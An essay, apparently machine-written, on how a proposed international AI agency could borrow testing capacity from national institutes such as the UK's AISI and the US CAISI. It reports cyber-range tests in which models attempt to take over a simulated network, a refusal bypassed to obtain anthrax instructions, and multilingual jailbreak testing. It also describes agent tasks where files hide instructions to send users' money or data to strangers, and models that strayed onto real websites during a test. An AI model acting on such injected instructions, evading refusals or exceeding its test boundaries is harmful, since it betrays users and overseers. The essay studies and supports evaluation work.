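# An international AI agency that relies on national testing institutes

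## What the agency would need from national institutes

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would set standards for advanced AI and check that developers meet them. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries signed a call, led by Finland and Norway, for stronger controls on frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). Their proposals included exploring a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. At the UN General Assembly that month, governments also floated a framework convention, a set of global principles and mandatory testing, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*.

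Verifying anything about a model requires testing it. The public bodies best able to do this belong to a few states, chiefly the United Kingdom and the United States, and an agency founded in the next few years would very likely have to borrow their staff, their computers or at least their findings. This would be hard because these bodies themselves depend on private companies for access to the models, and those companies, mostly American, answer to their own governments.

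### One test, from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on a simulated corporate network it built, called "The Last Ones". The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to work through 32 steps, from scouting the machines around it to taking over the whole system. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish.

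In April 2026 AISI had Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, attack this network ten times. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reached the end in three attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) and reported in May that it had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish.

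The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access, but declined to say whether it could beat a well-defended one. Ten attempts is also a small sample. If the April and May versions had been equally good at The Last Ones, each finishing about 45% of the time, chance alone would still produce a gap of three or more successes in about one comparison in four. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but doesn't establish how large it was.

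AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model was still getting further as it approached that limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens. The result therefore depends on the network, the token limit and the tools as well as the model, and an agency that received only the score "six out of ten" could do very little with it.

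The May result also suggests why a tester may need access to a model more than once. Nobody had released a new model between the two tests. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that later versions of one model can shift estimates of what the frontier can do. A tester who sees each model only once, before launch, can miss that shift.

The Last Ones measures a dangerous capability, but evaluators also do other kinds of work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes tests of propensity (whether the model deceives or covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend), tests of safeguards under deliberate attack, and "human uplift" studies, which assess how much a model helps a malicious person carry out a real harmful task. An agency with a broad mandate would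 want all of these.

### What a tester needs

The tester needs the model itself before release, while the developer can still fix or withhold it. Often the tester also needs a version with reduced safeguards. If a public model refuses to write attack code, the tester learns that the refusal works on that day, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who found a way round it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, has agreements under which developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

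The depth of access also matters. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels. With black-box access, a tester can do little more than send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word of output, and may let the tester train the model further on chosen data. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the architecture, the training data and the developer's design notes. Each level allows more rigorous testing but exposes more to theft. Nobody has settled how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers who sign it to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access", a phrase open to interpretation. The research by Hurel and colleagues, which Google supported, covers private evaluators but not governments, so it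 is a better guide to the kinds of access that exist than to what a state could insist on.

The institutes would also need computing power. Testing one model on one simulated network can take up to a billion tokens, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The developer's machines handle this if the institute uses the model through the developer's own service, but an institute that holds the weights has to find the hardware itself.

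Specialists are probably harder to find than hardware. They are needed to design the network, plant weaknesses in it and work out how long a human expert would take. For its narrower suite of cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Six tasks in that suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI accepts that some recent models are at the limit of what the suite can measure, and its staff are building harder tests with active defences. An agency would therefore need people who can keep making new tests, as well as the existing tests.

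Secure premises help protect a model from theft and stop it from acting outside the test. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this as an example of accidental exposure, one of seven categories of security risk they identify in outside testing. An AISI experiment in July 2026 showed the second risk. Some models with unrestricted internet access targeted real websites instead of the simulated ones, Eastern Eye reported. AISI halted some of its testing, acknowledged that it should have supervised the internet access more closely, and tightened its controls. AISI is one of the most experienced public testers in the world, so a new agency should expect to make similar mistakes with models that belong to others.

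To test whether a model helps with a weapon, a government may also have to compare the model's answers with classified knowledge. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Staff would presumably need security clearance, which states grant mainly to their own citizens, so an agency recruiting from 30 countries would have trouble putting together a team for such tests.

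### Who has these things now

A national institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has over 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has its own computing resources and what it calls priority access to top models. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had run more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), but its agreements with developers date from before the change. Other governments also have bodies working on AI evaluation, and ten members, including the European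 Union, meet in a forum called the Network for short.

AISI and CAISI both get their models through voluntary agreements with developers. No British law compels a developer to provide a model, and AISI can neither approve nor ban one. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but declined to rule out legislation. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU has gone further on paper, with an AI Act that requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing. But that duty falls short of giving a public body the model to test itself.

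An agency without testers of its own or in national institutes would have to judge models from what their developers publish. Komaitis points out that a small number of companies control much of the computing power, expertise and access, so national governments risk depending on the firms they want to regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. The agency would face the same risk, and it would be further from the firms than national governments are.

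Developers' own tests are useful because developers know more about their systems than any outsider and know how people will use them. But the developer also chooses the test, the token budget, the number of attempts and which results to publish, and The Last Ones shows how much depends on choices like these. An agency that could not rerun a test could not tell whether a low score was due to the model or to the way it was tested.

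Private evaluators are another possible source. METR, a research non-profit, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for covert misbehaviour, both assess frontier models. An agency could, and perhaps should, hire such groups. But they too need the developer's consent for access, and they have no government to press their case if the developer refuses.

Compared with these options, borrowing from national institutes looks like the obvious remedy. It would be quicker than building from nothing, and surely cheaper. The institutes have the people, the machines and working relationships with developers, and AISI has been measuring cyber capabilities since 2023. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, in a commentary for Project Syndicate, suggest that governments pool resources to strengthen AI safety research institutions and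 share technical testing facilities.

### The chain of dependence

The difficulty is that an institute's ability to help the agency depends on governments and the developer. If the agency asks AISI to test a new Anthropic model, AISI has to agree. AISI is part of a British ministry, so the host state (the state that owns, funds or has legal authority over the institute) can set its priorities or refuse the request. Anthropic also has to supply the model, which it does voluntarily, and it may object to AISI passing the findings on. Anthropic is in turn subject to the law of the developer's home state (the state whose law governs the company), here the United States.

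Events in the autumn of 2026 showed that a national institute can lose access to new American models. AISI said in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, though the hold had lifted by 12 October. Narayan, the minister responsible for AISI, announced the renewed access and said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind, and the UK is a close ally of the US. An agency that relied on AISI for access would get it indirectly, on terms no better than AISI's own.

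The US government can compel AI companies to restrict access to their models. In June a US directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as described in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A similarly worded directive could shut out an international agency's staff without mentioning the agency.

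The chain is shorter when CAISI tests an American model, because the host state and the home state are the same. The chain crosses one fewer border, and a single government controls both the tester and the permission.

The agency would need even less from national institutes to test open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. With enough hardware, it could test these models without asking anyone. They trail the frontier, but not by much. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An agency that tested only open models would therefore learn a good deal about dangers from models already available, but it could not warn anyone about a closed model before its release, which is the main reason for pre-release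 testing.

Who does the testing partly determines how much of the chain an agency depends on. In in-house testing, the agency's own staff test models on equipment the agency controls. In pooled testing, the agency uses the staff and facilities of national institutes. In mixed testing, the agency does some of the work itself and uses the institutes for the rest. In-house testing removes the national institute and the ministry that runs it from the chain, but Anthropic would still have to hand over the model, and the US government would still have to allow it to do so.

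## Choosing a design for pooled testing

An agency that relies on national institutes for testing has to agree with their governments on who does what. The main questions are who chooses the tests (down to the token limit and the number of attempts), who runs them, who keeps the raw data (the full record of what the model did at each step), who signs the result, and what happens if a host state refuses to take part.

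Suppose an American developer is about to release a new model, and the agency wants to know how far the model can get through The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Five arrangements could produce an answer. Only the forum of institutes exists today, so its row in the table describes current practice. The other rows are partly inference because the published proposals leave several details open.

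| Design | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Who holds the raw data | Who signs the result | If a host state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum of institutes | Each institute | Each institute | Each institute | Each institute, for its own tests | The others carry on without it |
| Agency that certifies national regulators | National regulators, within the agency's minimum standards | National regulators, or testers they approve | The national regulator | The regulator signs for the model, the agency for the regulator | The state loses its certificate, and perhaps some trade |
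| Agency that assigns tests to qualified laboratories | The agency | National laboratories | The laboratories, with a copy to the agency | The agency | The agency turns to another state's laboratory, if that laboratory can get the model |
| One lead institute | The lead institute, on request | The lead institute | The lead institute and its government | The lead institute | Other states lose the service |
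| New UN institution | Its staff or governing body | Undecided | Undecided | The institution | Depends on the treaty |

### Leaving each state to do its own testing

The existing forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare evaluation tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents. They also completed their first best-practice guidance, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International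 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

In the example, AISI could test the American model and either share its findings with the other nine members or keep them to itself. AISI would set the token limit, keep the logs and publish under its own name. If British ministers stopped the test, the other members could only complain. An agency built on the forum could adopt the forum's methods as standards and collect whatever findings the members chose to share. It couldn't order a test, which is a serious weakness but probably also why the US has stayed in.

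*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a design with stronger enforcement, in which an International AI Organization would certify states and leave firms and models to national regulators. Member states would first agree on minimum standards for how a country oversees AI, and the organization would then check each country's oversight against them. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. One precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states oversee aviation safety and leaves the inspection of aircraft to them.

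Certifying countries suits pooled testing because neither the model nor the secret test data has to cross a border. The agency would need auditors more than hacking specialists, and a state that refused to cooperate would lose trade. But a country needs a regulator before it can be certified, and neither AISI nor CAISI is one. Their countries, the two with the most testing experience, would therefore either fail certification or force the agency to lower its standard to one that voluntary agreements could meet.

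The trade penalty is also hard to believe when the uncertified country is the US, because a government that banned products made with American AI would cut its own firms off from much of the software they use. Even if the system worked, certification would show only that American officials test competently. If CAISI reported a reassuring score on The Last Ones, the agency could check whether CAISI had followed a sound procedure, but not whether the score was right.

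### Having some laboratories test for everyone

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends samples from its inspections to national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. An AI agency could similarly choose a test, check which institutes could run it properly, and assign the work. For the new American model, it might specify ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, ask AISI and Singapore's institute to run them separately, compare the two sets of logs, and publish the result under its own name. If one host state refused, the agency would assign the work to a laboratory in another country.

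Of the arrangements that rely wholly on borrowed laboratories, this one gives the agency the most control over the result. The agency would still need its own experts to set the proficiency tests and read the logs. The larger problem is that a closed model can't be divided and sent to several countries, as a chemical sample can. Every laboratory depends on the same developer and the same home state for access. Spare laboratories therefore protect the agency much better if Britain refuses to cooperate than if the United States does. The hold that the White House reportedly placed on British testers in the autumn of 2026 would probably also have covered a qualified laboratory in Singapore or Canada.

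In the lead-institute design, one country's institute replaces the pool, testing models and sharing its findings with the rest. Britain has had this role in mind for AISI from the beginning. At its launch in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would "act as a global hub on AI safety" (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). This design would be the quickest to set up because AISI already does this work. The agency could ask for a test of the new American model, but AISI would decide how to run the test, and would keep the logs and sign the report.

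AISI depends on the goodwill of developers, so a customer of AISI would too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this way of working has come under threat.

The customer would also have to consider Britain's own interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AISI's privileged access to models as an advantage for British security and growth, and says that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around the institute. A government that benefits from learning of a finding first has some reason to delay sharing it, or to share less of it. Even British officials acting in good faith might do this. If AISI found that a model could break into a widely used kind of software, they might reasonably want to protect British systems before the finding reached 30 other governments.

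### Creating a new UN institution

A UN institution would get its authority from a treaty or a decision of UN members. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) described four bodies that states might create: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The standards organisation would have the clearest need for regular testing if it monitored compliance. The paper came out in July 2023 and the certification proposal in August, so neither could have named the national institutes as its technical base. Britain launched the first of them, AISI, that November.

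A UN institution would therefore mainly determine who authorises a test and who signs the result. It could run the tests with its own staff, qualify national laboratories, audit national regulators or pay AISI. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the body he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison doesn't settle who would do the testing, because the IAEA runs its own laboratories and also sends samples to national ones.

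An AI agency could respond to a refusal as the IAEA responds to violations. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. But the US and the UK are among the five countries that can veto the Council's decisions. An AI agency with the same procedure could therefore put pressure on most states, but not on the two whose institutes it would need most.

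### What governments proposed in 2026

Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the call led by Finland and Norway on 21 September as a short appeal, initially with 22 signatures. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains three requests. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

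The Call doesn't specify how testing would be arranged or who would decide which evaluators are qualified. An institution that "enables" verification might run the tests itself, accredit others to run them or simply collect results. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and establishes no compulsory testing regime. It is reasonable for an appeal meant to attract as many leaders as possible to leave open details such as who keeps the logs, but the wording would fit any of the five designs, except perhaps a forum with no authority.

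The Call's list of signatories is more informative about testing than its text. The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Call stayed open for endorsement, which may explain Komaitis's later count of more than 30 countries. The leaders of five of the Network's ten members signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the Commission. The leaders of the other five, France, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, did not sign, nor did the leader of China, which is outside the Network. The Call therefore began without either of the governments that run the most experienced institutes.

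António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its wording about a new institution almost exactly, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He did not say who would do the testing. He encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier labs and safety institutes, to engage with the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel had just published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports. This gives the national institutes a way to put evidence before the UN, but it does not let the UN request a test.

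France was not among the original signatories, but President Emmanuel Macron pursued a similar aim at a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, held in Paris and online. In a post on 9 November, quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said they had all committed to better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, were to sign a common text, and that results "would feed into a public directory" unless they were sensitive. The French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, and the reports do not specify who would assess the models or who would decide that a result was too sensitive to publish.

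At the same meeting Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of AISI. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, was not looking for a lead institute. She pointed to the expertise of Japan's own institute and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

Burnham gave his offer a larger setting on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The deadline is the summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact would rest on four guardrails, which appear in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

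- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also said that he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise of our AI Security Institute to other countries". Among these proposals, his comes closest to naming a tester, and it resembles the lead-institute design. But another government cannot tell from the published terms whether it could request a test of a particular model, see the logs or read the full result. Developers might also object, since they give their models to AISI and not to the countries invited to use it. Burnham may mostly mean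 training, tools and advice, which would help other institutes but would not give an agency any findings. The "independent experts" in his third guardrail could be AISI's staff, private evaluators or somebody else.

He also has a diplomatic role in mind for Britain. In September he said that the country's expertise, including AISI's, could enable it to act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A broker that also supplies the test results may find it harder to persuade the other parties that it is neutral.

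Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI does not appear to have done so by 4 December. On 3 December, Narayan, the AI minister, was still describing the standards as something Britain would develop with India and other countries (ANI, *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*).

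Two documents from the same autumn could be mistaken for them. In October the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which set out the technical practices it thought most urgent. AISI presented these as best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards" and said it was not trying to impose requirements. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the other document, the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others accepted, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

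The lack of standards affects the choice of design. If AISI writes the standard for a good test and other countries adopt it, AISI will have partly decided, before any agency exists, who chooses the tests.

### The American objection

The US administration opposes global regulation of AI. In September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

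These complaints count against different designs. The worry about burdensome rules applies to any agency that could delay a release, but not to a forum, which has no such power. Chinese influence is a bigger concern in a UN institution, where China would be a member and might ask to see test data on American models. Under certification, that data would stay in the United States, but foreign auditors would grade American regulators and a poor grade would threaten American trade, so the US government would presumably dislike that too.

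The usual reply is that no country can manage the danger alone. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham based his appeal on a letter from AISI, whose directors wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would work for much more capable systems. Guterres warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". Smout and Piper's *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has asked specifically for more international cooperation in testing new models.

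American developers have made the administration's position harder to defend, because it is difficult to argue that foreigners are forcing oversight on American industry when two of its leading firms are asking for some. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that would let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic had said the week before that slowing global development would probably be a good thing if it were possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. The firms have a stake in the outcome, though, because a leading company can gain from rules that slow its rivals. Their support also doesn't address the complaint about China.

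A narrower reply, that testing a model doesn't regulate it, seems more promising. CAISI already tests American models, and the US belongs to a network whose members compare how they test. An agency that assigned tests and published results, but had no power to block a release, would avoid much of the American complaint about regulation. The signatories of the September Call can't easily make this argument, because they asked for mandatory testing. The argument would suit Burnham better if he limited the compact to methods and voluntary tests.

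Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs US and Chinese support. For testing, American consent is more urgent than Chinese consent, because most of the closed models an agency would want to examine before release come from developers governed by American law. Without American consent, the agency could still test open-weight models, set common methods and qualify laboratories so that they are ready when access improves.

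An agency that wants to issue results under its own name should probably aim for qualified laboratories. Britain's offer looks more like a lead institute. The two designs could start out almost identical, with AISI doing nearly all the work, so the founders should make sure the first agreement lets the agency set the tests, receive the logs and add other laboratories later. The usefulness of that last right depends on how many other institutes could do the testing.

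## What each institute can contribute

An agency could draw testers from all ten Network members, but AISI and CAISI have most of the experience with unreleased models. The other eight have mainly demonstrated their abilities in joint exercises, mostly on models that anyone could download. Before relying on any institute, the agency would need an inventory of its budget, staff, specialisms and access to unreleased models, and an estimate of how much of this the institute could spare. Each government funds its institute to serve its own needs, and governments and the agency will want the same specialists at the same time, just before a major release.

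### The two largest institutes

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The estimates differ mostly because the two outlets count CAISI's funding differently. Transformer adds a $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan, which a federal technology fund is paying out over two years, for a total of about $15 million this year. The Associated Press counts only the appropriation.

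Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or roughly $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is 5.9 times a CAISI budget of $15 million and 8.9 times one of $10 million. The two published ratios therefore describe much the same budgets, although "one-eighth" slightly overstates CAISI's budget relative to AISI's. The $10 million figure is safer for planning because the loan will run out.

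The funding gap between AISI and CAISI may well widen. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million. Neither Hürriyet Daily News nor techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) gives the period this covers. If it covered three years, AISI would have about £106 million a year, or 14 times CAISI's appropriation. Mint also mentions £240 million that AISI received in 2025. That sum would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year, so it too is probably multi-year funding and shouldn't be added to the annual budget. A bill before Congress in the summer would have raised CAISI's funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft would have authorised $100 million but, according to Transformer, had almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

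Staff numbers are less precise. AISI has over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. But a group that small is easily disrupted. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later the centre still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

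UK AISI covers a wider range of subjects than an agency could quickly cover on its own. *Updates on AISI's work* lists research on cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the persuasive power of chatbots, attempts by AI agents to sabotage safety research, and ways of monitoring agents that may work against their operators. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had written for the purpose.

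AISI also gives away much of its software, including Inspect, a framework for running evaluations that it released in April 2024. An agency could use Inspect without asking the British government for anything. Specialists are scarce, however, and Britain will soon need more of them. Its October package also included £165 million for a national AI biosecurity initiative, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). techUK adds that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for this work.

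CAISI's strengths are in benchmark testing and the evaluation of foreign models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, and has written guidance on running and analysing benchmark tests. The foreign models it examines include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both from Chinese developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's official remit and confirms its new name, its third in two years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The latest change probably followed President Trump's directive that federal agencies say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

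CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI's job therefore includes resisting some of what an international agency that asked for its help might want to do.

Both institutes have pre-release access, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both. Developers' documents suggest that AISI has achieved more with its access. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work, though better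 evidence of how much outsiders can learn from it.

### What Britain and the US have tested together

The agency's hardest task would be getting testers from several governments to examine the same model before its release. Britain and the US have done this at least twice. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. They published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, and another of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

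These tests show that institutes can test an unreleased model together, but the conditions were unusually good. The two institutes belong to close allies, and OpenAI says it signed voluntary agreements with both, so neither had to rely on the other's access. Singapore or Kenya would be in a very different position if they joined such a test at the agency's request.

In a recent example, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint preliminary assessment on 23 July. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, averaged 11.

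The second test used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 weaknesses. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

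Two institutes on different continents thus produced comparable figures within a week of a model's launch, a service that would be useful to an agency. But the assessment was preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a selection of their cyber tests. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

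The assessment also credits the work throughout to "UK AISI / CAISI" without saying which institute did what. The result is considerably stronger if both institutes ran The Last Ones and got similar scores than if AISI ran it alone and CAISI ran ExploitBench. An agency that commissioned such a test should insist on knowing who ran it, because a result credited to both institutes may have come from only one.

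### The Network's joint exercises

The Network's own exercises have involved more institutes and had less at stake. It held the first in November 2024 and the second in February 2025, and published the results of the third in July 2025. Nine members took part in the second and third, and the United States does not appear among them. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but the reports themselves name only nine.

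#### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise examined whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They started with 699 English prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals). They then translated these into the other nine languages, which produced over 6,000 new prompts.

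Singapore's institute ran the tests of two language models in all ten languages, wrote the grading guide and analysed the results. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) credits Japan and the UK as joint leaders, but Vij and colleagues name only Singapore. A third language model graded every answer. People at each participating institute then regraded the answers in one to three languages. If the two grades differed, the human one counted. A full set would have come to nearly 14,000 answers, which was a lot of work for fluent speakers.

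Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%. They were weaker in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Kiswahili, so the problem is not confined to languages with little training data. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks and strongest at protecting intellectual property. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, they began with a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway. A grader who only looked for a warning could easily miss this.

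#### Testing agents

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists about 160 tasks, which the institutes presented in nine languages. Some were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A few were merely careless requests, such as posting some tweets when one of them contained a password.

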